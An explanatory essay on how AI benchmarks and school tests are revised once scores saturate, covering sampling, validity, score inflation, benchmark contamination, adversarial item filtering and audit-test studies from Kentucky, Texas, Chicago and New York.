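# Adapting tests after the fact to keep an AI from passing

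## What a test score stands for, and how tests get changed

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Models improve so quickly that most may score near full marks on a benchmark that separated them well a year earlier. The people who run it then usually change it. Some add similar questions, some write harder ones, and some keep only the questions that current models get wrong. In schools, scores on a familiar test tend to rise faster than learning does, a related problem that examiners have faced for much longer. In both settings, the revised test often keeps its old name and produces the same kind of score, so readers compare new scores with old ones. Whether that comparison means anything depends on how the testers picked the new questions.

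### The sample and the domain

Test makers call a single question or task an item. An arithmetic test for the end of primary school might have 50 items, five on each of ten topics, such as long division and comparing decimals. A teacher uses the answers only to judge how well a pupil does arithmetic in general, including the many thousands of sums that the test leaves out.

*Measuring Up*, an essay on school testing (Koretz, 2008), illustrates the same problem with vocabulary. Koretz says a typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, a figure Education Week (2008) repeats. A vocabulary test has room for perhaps 40, but that can be enough. The test maker writes a specification that lists the parts of the domain and the weight of each, then writes items that sample the domain, much as a pollster samples voters.

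Scores on a random sample of items vary by chance. A pupil or AI model that would get 80% of all the sums in the domain right has an expected score of 40 on 50 random sums, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 items, so a score of 37 or 43 would be unremarkable. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the particular items in the set, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the items in the set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ across that universe.

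A test score also depends on the mix of item difficulties. Koretz points out that everyone would score near zero on a vocabulary test made of words like "siliculose" and get full marks on one made of words like "bath", so neither test would help rank people. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a general formula in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*: a benchmark score is the average of s(z) over the items, where z is an item's difficulty and s(z) is the model's success rate at that difficulty. Changing the spread of z can therefore reverse the ranking of two models even if neither model changes. For example, if model A gets 95% of easy sums and 50% of hard ones, and model B gets 90% and 60%, then A leads by 43 to 42 on a test with 40 easy items and 10 hard ones. With 10 easy items and 40 hard ones, B leads by 33 to 29.5.

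### From a score to a claim

A construct is the ability or knowledge that testers want to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so people infer it from answers. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score. On the usual modern view, it is a property of the interpretation, and a test itself can be called valid only loosely. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies that view to AI and quotes its classic statement, by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

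Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving them is reasonable evidence that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and many other things that olympiad problems don't test. Similarly, a score of 45 on the 50 sums is evidence that the taker would do well on another 50 sums from the same specification, but weaker evidence that it could keep a shop's accounts.

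The assumption that someone who can do hard sums can mostly do easy ones is less reliable for AI than for children. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes systems that solve complex differential equations but may also output that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. A sample of questions that would represent the domain for schoolchildren may therefore miss a model's odd weaknesses, which gives testers a legitimate reason to look for them.

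### How a score comes out too high

In Koretz's story, someone gets hold of the 40-word vocabulary test and gives each applicant a short lesson on every word just before the exam. Scores rise sharply, and the employer can no longer use them to judge who has the larger vocabulary. The test was sound, but after the lessons, knowing the sample of 40 words was no longer good evidence of knowing the wider domain. Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the ability people take them to show.

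Scores can become inflated even if no one sees the exact items in advance. Education Week (2008) reproduced a mathematics item in which pupils had to write "three thousand nine hundred eight" in digits, one of several items whose format was repeated from year to year. A teacher who notices the pattern can drill that format and skip related material. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the material a test omits is no great problem when the stakes are low, but that high stakes give schools a strong incentive to concentrate on what the test covers.

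Suppose half of the 50 items on the arithmetic test return each year in a form that a coach can predict. A test taker with a true rate of 80% prepares for those 25 items and gets them all right, but doesn't improve on the rest. It now scores 25 plus 20, or 45 out of 50. If the predictable forms are a very small part of the whole domain, its true rate is still about 80%, so its score of 90% is about ten points too high.

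With AI models, this error can also come from contamination, which occurs when test items, sometimes with their answers, are in the internet text that developers train the models on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs from public projects, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the bugs. The size of the effect is harder to determine. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which responds to the problem by testing models on newly published text, notes that overlap with training data affects some models more than others.

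Tests are usually changed because of saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the paper calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of items as the effective test size. If the best model gets 49 of our 50 sums right and the fifth-best gets 47, the index is 0.86, which the paper classes as high. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above.

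Saturation alone doesn't show why models score high. The models may have seen the test items, or their developers may have tuned them to the format. They may also have mastered arithmetic, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, in which case the high score is correct and the test is just no longer useful for ranking.

### Five ways to change the test

To interpret a score on a revised test, a reader mainly needs to know what the testers knew about the test taker when they chose the items.

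Testers can draw new items to the same specification. In the arithmetic test, this means 50 new sums, five on each topic. The taker's high score may have prompted the redraw, but the testers don't use its answers to choose the new items. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) divides AI benchmarks of this kind into those that add newly dated material and those that regenerate old items, whether by rule, by a language model or by hand. A redraw removes the benefit of memorised answers, but it does less against a coach who has learned the format, because a sum with new numbers in an old template is still predictable. Newly published questions may also repeat old ones that the taker has already seen. Even between fairly drawn versions, scores will differ by chance, and a gap of four items is ordinary for the 80% taker.

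Test makers can raise the difficulty by a standard that does not depend on the taker, such as using longer numbers or following the syllabus for the next school year. They then use only the fact that the old test was too easy for the taker, not which items it missed. The new score has a clear but different meaning, so a drop from 45 to 30 is not evidence that anyone got worse at arithmetic. A standard that works is hard to find. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

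Harder tests may not last either. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic coding tasks, as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit then put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the best model must have passed a fair number of the broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

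A more direct method is to remove the items that a model gets right. This kind of refresh is adversarial, and the model whose failures decide which items stay is the adversary model. The filter can be loose or strict. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected elementary questions, some of them plain arithmetic, and admitted a seed question only if at least one of five named models got it wrong at least once in four tries. One wrong answer in twenty attempts was therefore enough, and the top five models still scored 96% to 98% per attempt on the finished benchmark. A rule requiring every model to fail on every try would have produced a very different set.

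Keeping only the items that a model fails also keeps flawed items. If the official answer to a sum is wrong, a model that does the sum correctly is marked wrong, and the item stays in the test. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the tasks.

People can also keep writing items until they find ones a model fails. This tailors the test to the model more than filtering does, because the writer sees each answer and can use it to choose the next item. A writer who catches the model ranking 2.11 above 2.9 will probably try 3.14 against 3.8, and then a dozen more. If the specification called for five items on decimals, the new test might have twenty, all comparing numbers of unequal length. Each would be a fair arithmetic question, but the set would no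 longer represent arithmetic as a whole.

Finally, testers can replace the task format, for instance by asking for written answers instead of multiple choice, or by having the taker run a simulated shop till. Their choice of format may depend heavily on what they know about the taker, or hardly at all. Koretz describes pupils who learn to eliminate wrong options without learning to solve the equation, and a switch to written answers removes that gain without targeting anyone's particular mistakes. But if testers try six formats and adopt the one where the model does worst, they have chosen the format based on its failures. A new format can also test something the old one didn't, so a model might fail at the till because it misreads the display. Changing the format also doesn't reliably restore a test's power to separate models. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation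 between the 28 benchmarks in their sample with closed answer formats and the 31 with open-ended ones.

### How a score comes out too low

Suppose the testers draw 250 new sums to the original specification and give them to the 80% taker, which gets 200 right. They discard those 200 and publish the 50 it got wrong as the new arithmetic test. On the answers already recorded, the taker scores zero. Its arithmetic hasn't changed since it scored 45 on the old version, or 40 on an honest one.

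A second model that also gets 80% of the domain right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 40 on the new test. The leaderboard would then show a large gap between two models that are equally good at arithmetic. If the first model took the test again, it would probably score higher, because some of its mistakes will have been slips that it doesn't repeat. How much higher depends on how consistent its errors are.

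Choosing items based on a taker's answers doesn't by itself invalidate a test, and adaptive tests do it by design. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI evaluations, describes a method called Fluid that updates its estimate of a model's ability after every answer and then picks the unused item that would be most informative. The final score is that estimate, which accounts for item difficulty, so a model isn't penalised for getting harder sums. A plain percentage on the 50 leftover sums doesn't adjust for difficulty. The survey's condition for adaptive selection is that researchers record every selection and state how they calculate the final score.

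The same benchmark can have both errors. On SWE-bench Verified, exposure to the solutions raised scores while faulty tests lowered them by rejecting correct work, and the published percentage doesn't show how far the two effects offset each other.

One way to find out whether a change to a test has altered the meaning of its score is to give an audit test, a second set of items on the same construct that nobody had in mind when preparing the taker or selecting the test's items. On 50 audit items, the coached taker's score should fall from 45 to about 40, and the score of the taker whose failures made up the new test should rise from zero to about 40. The check depends on agreement about what belongs in the domain. If one tester thinks that comparing decimals of unequal length is a tenth of arithmetic and another thinks it is a curiosity, they will build different audit tests and reach different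 verdicts on the same score.

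## School studies that checked rising scores against a second test

In 1988 J. J. Cannell reported that almost every US state, and most school districts, described their pupils as above average. Two years later Linn, Graue and Sanders concluded that the rising scores behind such claims were partly spurious, because results on an independent national assessment did not confirm them. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave pupils in a school district a second test. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons for whole states and cities, mostly using existing scores.

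### How an audit study works

The researchers measure how far scores have risen over some years on a high-stakes test, meaning one whose results bring rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools. They compare that trend with the trend on a second test that covers much the same content but whose results have few consequences, so teachers have had no reason to prepare pupils for it. Either the same pupils take both tests, or comparable random samples do. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should improve by about as much on any reasonable mathematics test, so a rise that appears only on the high-stakes test is probably inflation.

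The two tests usually have different scales, so researchers express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.6 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about the 73rd percentile. If a state's pupils gain that much on the high-stakes test and only 0.2 on the audit test, about a third of the gain shows up on the audit test.

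In the US the second test has usually been the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains that NAEP is used because it is broad, it reflects some agreement about what schools should teach, and teachers rarely prepare pupils for it. But it covers only three grades, and not every year, so many state results can't be checked against it. Partly for that reason, Koretz and Béguin suggest placing audit items inside the main test instead.

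### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues had a better comparison than NAEP, because the district they studied had recently switched tests. The large, poor, urban district bought ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers. It used one the researchers call Test C through the spring of 1986, and Test B from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

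The scores are grade equivalents, which give the school year and month in which a typical pupil performs at that level. A typical third-grader tested in spring scores 3.7, and a difference of 0.1 is one month of schooling.

| Score of the median school, grade 3 | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year in use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
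| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C in 1990, given again by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and had recovered by 1990. Koretz and colleagues call this the traditional pattern when a district changes tests. They attribute the fall to unfamiliarity with the test and to newer norms. A grade equivalent compares pupils with a national sample that the publisher tested earlier, and Test B's sample was seven years more recent and harder to match. Moving Test C to newer norms lowered the median school by only a month or two in mathematics, so norms probably explain the smaller part of the fall.

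Third-graders' mathematics results in the district rose by six months on Test B between 1987 and 1990, but the median school scored four months lower on Test C in 1990 than in 1986. The researchers converted the 1990 Test C result to newer norms and got a grade equivalent of 3.7, which was six months below that year's Test B result and the same as the Test B result from 1987. Pupils had not had years of preparation for Test B in 1987 or for Test C in 1990, so third-graders' mathematics may hardly have changed between those years, although the two tests' scales don't match exactly.

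About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so the scores compare the same children. In mathematics the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, one of them by more than three years. Another five did better on Test C, by three months at most.

Reading scores fell by eight months in 1987 and never recovered. By 1990 the median school was doing about equally well on both reading tests. This fits the inflation account, since reading scores had not climbed back, but other comparisons in reading did find a gap. The researchers also wrote an alternative test that covered the same content as Test B with different kinds of question, some open-ended and some with several right options. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers first calibrated the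 test against Test B in two other districts. The district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower on the alternative test than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading.

Another group of about 135 pupils took a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same design, a few weeks after the official test. The researchers wanted to know whether pupils would try less hard on a test that didn't count, and the pupils scored within a month or two percentile points of their official results. If teachers had drilled the exact questions on the official form, scores should have dropped on the parallel one, unless the extra practice happened to cancel the drop. The inflation seems to have come from teachers preparing pupils for the kind of question that Test B asked.

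### Kentucky, Texas, Chicago and New York

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Education Week reported that rising scores could earn teachers bonuses worth millions of dollars across the state, and schools that fell short could face outside intervention. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1995 finding by Hambleton and colleagues that fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS had risen by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, while scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) had not risen. A gain of that size would move an average pupil to about the 77th percentile.

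Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Koretz and Barron's follow-up for RAND, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), examined how much of the rise was real. The 2016 paper lists the follow-up among several studies that found gains two to six times as large on the high-stakes test as on the audit test.

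Texas is another case, though scores on the audit test rose there too. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that the state's fourth-graders had improved on NAEP mathematics by significantly more than pupils nationally, but by less than they had on the state's own test. RAND published the report two weeks before a presidential election, and another RAND team had recently praised Texas's progress on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two as in direct conflict. They did disagree about the size of the NAEP gains, but a state can beat the national trend on NAEP and still have inflated scores on its own test.

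Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, compared the state's exit exam with a college-readiness test. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils passing all three parts rose by 20% on the exit exam but fell from 65.2% to 43.3% on the college-readiness test. This is weaker evidence than the NAEP comparison because pupils who take a college-readiness test are not a random sample of those who take an exit exam, and the mix of pupils taking it may have changed over the three years.

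Chicago was the first large American city to adopt a comprehensive accountability system for its schools. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, a summary of his own research for Education Next, Jacob examines whether the gains that followed were genuine. He compared them with results on an audit test, a lower-stakes test that pupils already took. The 2016 paper also includes his 2005 study among those that found gains two to six times as large on the high-stakes test as on the audit test. It cites his work and the Texas study for a more troubling result, that poor and minority pupils appeared to be catching up with others on the high-stakes tests but not on the audit tests.

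New York is the clearest case. Koretz and colleagues report that the average eighth-grade mathematics score on New York's tests rose nearly seven times as much in the first three years of a new state testing programme as the state's NAEP average did over the four years spanning the same period. The state's education commissioner and the head of its board of regents publicly called the state results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

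### Reallocation and coaching

That promise makes sense only if predictability was the cause. Koretz and Béguin use a simple model to explain how it could be. A score depends on many elements of performance, from adding fractions to being comfortable with multiple-choice questions. The test weight of element i is λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ, or how much the score ζ changes when a pupil's performance πᵢ on that element changes. Each element also has an inference weight, its importance to the conclusion people draw from the score.

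Koretz and Béguin point out that nobody ever states inference weights precisely. But suppose they were numbers wᵢ that added up to 1, as the test weights do, and that both the score and the ability were weighted averages. Inflation would then be

Σ (λᵢ − wᵢ) Δπᵢ

where Δπᵢ is the change in performance on element i. If pupils improve equally on everything, this comes to zero however lopsided the test is. An imperfect test can therefore track learning quite well until people start preparing for it.

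Suppose an arithmetic syllabus has twenty equally important topics, and a 50-item test covers the same ten every year. A pupil gets 70% of the questions right on every topic. Her teacher notices which topics are tested and spends more time on those and less on the others. She rises to 90% on the tested topics and slips to 65% on the rest. Her test score goes up by 20 percentage points, from 35 out of 50 to 45. Across the whole syllabus she has gone from 70% to 77.5%, so 7.5 points of the gain are real and 12.5 are inflation.

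Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation. The pupil did get better at the tested topics, and the score for each of them is accurate. Only the total is misleading, because it no longer represents the topics left out. Reallocation also happens between subjects. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, cite studies in which schools moved teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones.

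Coaching, the other way to inflate a score, means teaching pupils to exploit details of the test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. The standard example concerns Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle as the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. Pupils can't easily work out square roots by hand, so item writers use triangles whose sides are whole numbers. A preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test therefore gave pupils two "popular Pythagorean ratios" to use, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, along with their multiples. A pupil who has memorised them sees sides of 6 and 8, writes down 10, and gets the mark without knowing the theorem. The same pupil couldn't solve a triangle with sides of 4 and 6, even with a calculator, so the score is wrong even for this single topic.

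Some of the patterns that coaches exploit arise unintentionally from test writers' habits. Koretz and Béguin mention a writer who always draws straight-line graphs with a positive slope and a positive intercept. Other patterns are deliberate, because examiners need successive versions of a test to be alike so that they can compare scores between years. The Educational Testing Service has developed templates for producing near-copies of items. Tight budgets also make successive versions more alike.

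There is direct evidence that the gains occur on predictable items. Ho and Polikoff cite Jennings and Bearak (2014) among the work showing that teachers spend class time on practice tests, tricks for particular types of item and content they expect to come up. According to the 2016 paper, Jennings, Bearak and Koretz traced the narrowing racial gap in New York mathematics scores to black and Hispanic pupils' improvement on items from predictably tested parts of the curriculum. The same paper describes a study by Shen that sorted items by how "teachable" they were. Schools improved more on the teachable items, and the difference was larger in disadvantaged schools.

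Score inflation also seems to depend on teachers' incentives. Where a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, teachers gain most by focusing on pupils just below the pass mark. Several studies found that these pupils made extra progress on high-stakes tests, but Jennings and Sohn found no matching progress on low-stakes ones.

### Other explanations for the gap

A critic named Carey argued in Education Week that state tests follow state standards and national tests follow others, so a gap between them shows only that mismatch. The objection has some force for comparisons with NAEP, since a state that decides to teach more algebra and less geometry can legitimately do worse on a geometry-heavy audit test. It is weaker against the 1991 study, which used one alternative test that followed the district's curriculum framework and another audit test that the district had used four years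 before. Koretz replied, also in Education Week, that aligning a test with standards does not prevent inflation if teachers drop other material that matters to the conclusion drawn from the scores. Kentucky's test was built on state standards, and it produced some of the worst score inflation on record.

Carey's objection still partly holds, because somebody has to decide what matters. If parents and employers care only about the ten tested topics in the arithmetic example, the pupil's whole 20-point gain is real. Koretz and colleagues assumed in 1991 that the public wants to know about mathematics "rather broadly defined", which seems right for a state's headline results.

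Pupils may also try less hard when nothing is at stake. If this lowers their scores by the same amount every year, the trend on the audit test is unaffected, so Koretz and Béguin consider motivation a smaller problem for trends than for one-off comparisons. Motivation could still matter if effort on the high-stakes test rose over the years. In the 1991 district, results on the parallel form suggest that effort was not the explanation.

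Average scores on the audit test can also shift because different pupils take it. Kentucky's average on NAEP fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain that seemed to show a delayed improvement in learning. Wise noted that the share of the weighted sample excluded from the average also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional 5% would have averaged 40 points below the rest, excluding them raised the average by about two points, a third of the apparent gain.

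*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay hostile to this line of research, calls the evidence thin and objects that the main experiment took place in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. It blames lax security and cheating for the inflated scores. The anonymity is a weakness, since nobody can go back and check, but it was a condition of access. Another district pulled out weeks before testing because of the political risk of being recognised. The later findings come from named states with published scores. Cheating does happen. Ho and Polikoff cite an estimate that about 5% of Chicago teachers had probably cheated on the tests, and an audit test can't distinguish cheating from coaching. But leaked answers would not have helped pupils on the parallel form in 1991.

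Some of the gains are genuine, however. Ho and Polikoff review studies that compared states before and after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which imposed test-based accountability nationwide. One, by Dee and Jacob, found that the law raised elementary mathematics scores on NAEP itself by around a quarter of a standard deviation. In Texas, Deming and colleagues followed pupils from schools that were close to being labelled "Low Performing" in the 1990s. Those schools raised their scores on the high-stakes test, and their pupils were later more likely to go to college and earned more at 25. A National Research Council panel was less positive in 2011, judging the effects on low-stakes tests small, and close to zero in several programmes. Ho and Polikoff reply that newer and better studies have more positive results, but they still recommend checking any gain on a state test against a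 test like NAEP. A large rise on a high-stakes test is usually part learning and part inflation, and scores on that test alone can't show how much is due to each.

### From school tests to AI benchmarks

The school studies support replacing predictable items in AI tests, but they suggest that putting new numbers in old templates is not enough. In the 1991 district, students scored as high on a parallel form, with new questions built to Test B's design, as on Test B itself. Their scores fell only when the researchers used another publisher's test or asked for the same content in a different format. Benchmarks that regenerate old questions by rule, and the fresh copies of benchmarks that AI researchers have written as checks, are much like parallel forms, so a small drop in scores on them is better evidence against memorisation than against narrow preparation.

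A lower score on a new version also doesn't have to mean lower ability. This is easier to see with AI than with schools. The third-graders of 1987 were different children from those of 1986, so they could conceivably have been worse at mathematics. With AI, testers can give the same unchanged model both versions on the same day. If its score falls, either the old score was inflated or the new test is harder for it. In the district, both contributed to the fall.

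The rise in scores afterwards is just as hard to interpret. The best pass rate on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Newer models had probably become better at programming, but some of the gain may have been specific to the benchmark. Third-graders in the 1991 district also recovered half a school year on Test B, with little matching gain on Test C. Separating general improvement from benchmark-specific gains would take an audit test that developers had not prepared for.

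None of these studies tested what happens when examiners choose items because the test taker fails them. The publisher of Test B did not know which questions this district's pupils would miss, and NAEP's writers do not pick items because New York's pupils find them hard. In terms of the model above, the examiners fixed the test weights and the teachers changed pupils' performance to suit them. In an adversarial refresh, the AI stays the same and the testers shift the weights towards whatever it does worst, so its score falls whether or not the old one was inflated. Suppose the examiners in the arithmetic example responded to the pupil's 90% by building a new test entirely from the ten topics her teacher had neglected. She would score 65%, which is 12.5 points below her true rate across the syllabus. The old score was too high by the same amount.

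## School and admission tests whose questions were changed on purpose

When New York's officials promised less predictable tests, they also committed to research on score inflation. The New York State Education Department (NYSED) let Koretz and colleagues add audit items to its mathematics tests in two trials, and the state's own change to the tests gave them an unplanned third. These trials come closest to an experiment on whether changed questions can expose narrow preparation. The researchers looked for questions that covered mathematics pupils ought to know but departed from the test's usual patterns. Other examiners have chosen questions based on who was likely to answer them correctly. South Korean examiners used very hard questions to separate the best-prepared candidates, a legal settlement in Illinois favoured questions with small gaps in results between black and white applicants,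 and examiners in Moscow picked problems to keep certain applicants out.

### Audit items inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin call a test with built-in audit items a self-monitoring assessment. Pupils answer the audit items and the ordinary items in one sitting, so a gap between scores on the two is unlikely to come from differences in effort or in who took the test, and may indicate score inflation.

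Audit items can differ from ordinary ones in content or in style. A content audit item tests material that is important to what the test is meant to measure but that the main test regularly omits. A style audit item tests familiar material in an unfamiliar form, such as a right-angled triangle whose sides are not all whole numbers. Koretz and Béguin cite some earlier evidence that style matters, from a 2004 study by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless of mathematics items from the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. Test takers generally found close variants of an item easier than items that shared its mathematics but not its style.

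Deciding when to add the audit items is hard. If the test includes them from the first year, before anyone has coached pupils for it, researchers can measure how difficult they are relative to the ordinary items and watch for later changes. But in the first year nobody knows which patterns will recur, or which of them teachers will exploit. Coaches may also learn to recognise the audit items. To reduce that risk, Koretz and Béguin suggest calibrating several sets at the start and rotating them.

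If researchers wait a few years, they can study old papers and test-preparation books before writing audit items, but by then they have lost the baseline. Testers normally compare years using linking items, which appear in both years' tests, and they assume that these items stay equally hard. If coaching alone raises pupils' success on the linking items from 60% to 75%, the testers will record a rise in ability. If only half the pupils then get a new audit item right, the testers will conclude that the item is hard and miss the inflation. Giving both kinds of item to uncoached pupils in another state would restore the baseline, but those schools have little to gain from taking part, and their pupils may follow a different curriculum.

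Researchers can still compare groups without a baseline. Schools that coach more heavily should show a larger gap between scores on ordinary items and audit items, however hard the audit items are. The New York trials relied on this comparison.

Some specialists in educational measurement had concerns about the proposal, which Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) set out in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a four-page comment in the same journal. Audit items take up testing time. If they count towards the score, pupils lose marks on material that past papers gave their teachers no reason to expect, which may be unfair. If they don't count, the official score remains inflated and the audit serves only as a warning.

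### Finding the patterns in New York's tests

To write the audit items, Koretz and colleagues arranged the past items for each state standard in date order. A standard is an entry in the state's syllabus, such as applying percentages to sales tax and discounts. In the first five years of the eighth-grade test, 11 of the 12 items on that standard gave pupils a starting amount and a percentage. Pupils had to calculate that percentage of the amount and, in some items, add or subtract it. A teacher could teach this as a routine. An audit item could instead give the sale price and the discount and require pupils to find the original price.

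The researchers looked for narrowing at four points and wrote or selected items to match each:

- Some topics were missing from New York's standards but present in the NAEP framework or in the Massachusetts standards.
- Some standards were on New York's list, but the test had never covered them.
- Some standards had such narrow wording that they almost dictated the question. One asked pupils to work out the relationships between pairs of angles where a line crosses two parallel lines.
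- Within a standard, the items sometimes covered only part of the material or always presented it in the same way, as if a standard on moving and enlarging shapes produced only questions about rotation.

Most audit items came from published tests, including NAEP, an international mathematics survey and the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state tests. The researchers favoured items that required understanding rather than routine procedure, and left out very easy ones. For the last two kinds of narrowing, they changed as little as possible, so that a pupil who missed an audit item would probably have done so because of the unfamiliar feature. They recognised that this might make some audit items too similar to the ordinary ones to detect anything.

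Including topics missing from the state's standards is the most disputable choice. Teachers can reasonably say that nobody asked them to teach those topics, so the researchers flagged the results that depended on them. The choice of some other audit items depended partly on pupils' results. After the first trial, the researchers replaced several eighth-grade items that had not worked well as audits, which could have made the next trial more likely to find a gap.

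### The three trials

| Trial | Audit items | Pupils | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate field test | Six per version, chosen by the researchers | Small random samples | Few pupils, with little reason to try hard |
| Live state test | At most four per version, chosen by the researchers | Large samples | Very few audit items per pupil |
| Newly tested standards | More per pupil, chosen by the state's contractor | Nearly all pupils | Only one kind of audit item |

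The first trial used a test that the state ran only to try out new questions. In the second, the researchers placed audit items in slots that the live test reserved for unscored questions. All the pupils in a school took the same version of the test, and schools were assigned to versions at random or by representative grouping. The third trial was unplanned. In response to concerns about score inflation, the state had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before, and the researchers treated these questions as audit items.

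For each pupil, the researchers subtracted the share of audit items answered correctly from the share of ordinary items answered correctly. They then checked whether this gap was larger where earlier research had found more test preparation. Teachers have most reason to coach pupils who finished up to three marks below the "Proficient" pass mark the year before, and the researchers trusted the comparison involving these pupils most. They also compared poor pupils with others, and schools that had many poor pupils with schools that had few.

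The results were clearest in fourth grade. In all seven versions of the test that the researchers kept for analysis, pupils from just below the pass mark had a significantly larger gap than other pupils. Poverty was more weakly related to the gap. In the trial with newly tested standards, both poor pupils and schools with more of them had larger gaps, but a pupil's own poverty had about a third of the effect of having been just below the pass mark. The live test gave the expected result for poverty in two of its three fourth-grade versions, and the small field test showed no significant effect.

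Only two seventh-grade versions were reliable enough to keep, and both showed a larger gap for pupils from just below the pass mark. The researchers kept four eighth-grade versions. Of the two from the live test, one showed the effect and the other showed essentially none. The two from the field test had no clear pattern.

The eighth-grade part of the third trial had many pupils and a relatively large number of audit items, which should have made it one of the best audits. But pupils' results on the two sets of items were so similar that the gap between them was almost pure noise. The rest of that year's eighth-grade test had also become harder. Koretz and colleagues suggest that the state had made the whole test less predictable, so the audit items no longer stood out. If that is right, a small gap can mean that pupils had learned the material or that the ordinary items had also become hard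 to coach for.

### Why so many results were unclear

The researchers discarded nearly half of the test versions because the gap was too unreliable to analyse. Reliability is the share of the differences between pupils' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. For a gap between two scores with the same spread, it is

((r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Suppose the main test has a reliability of 0.9, a set of four audit items has a reliability of 0.4, and the correlation between them is 0.55. The reliability of the gap is then 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22, so nearly four-fifths of the variation between pupils in the gap is chance. In New York many versions did much worse than this, and the researchers kept any whose gap had a reliability above 0.05.

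Testing more pupils helps average out this noise, but only four audit items may still miss whatever teachers were coaching. The researchers therefore consider their trials biased against finding inflation. In most of the versions they discarded, the pupils just below the pass mark still showed a larger gap. Koretz and colleagues conclude that the method worked as expected in many of the trials, but that more research on designing audit items is needed because of the null findings.

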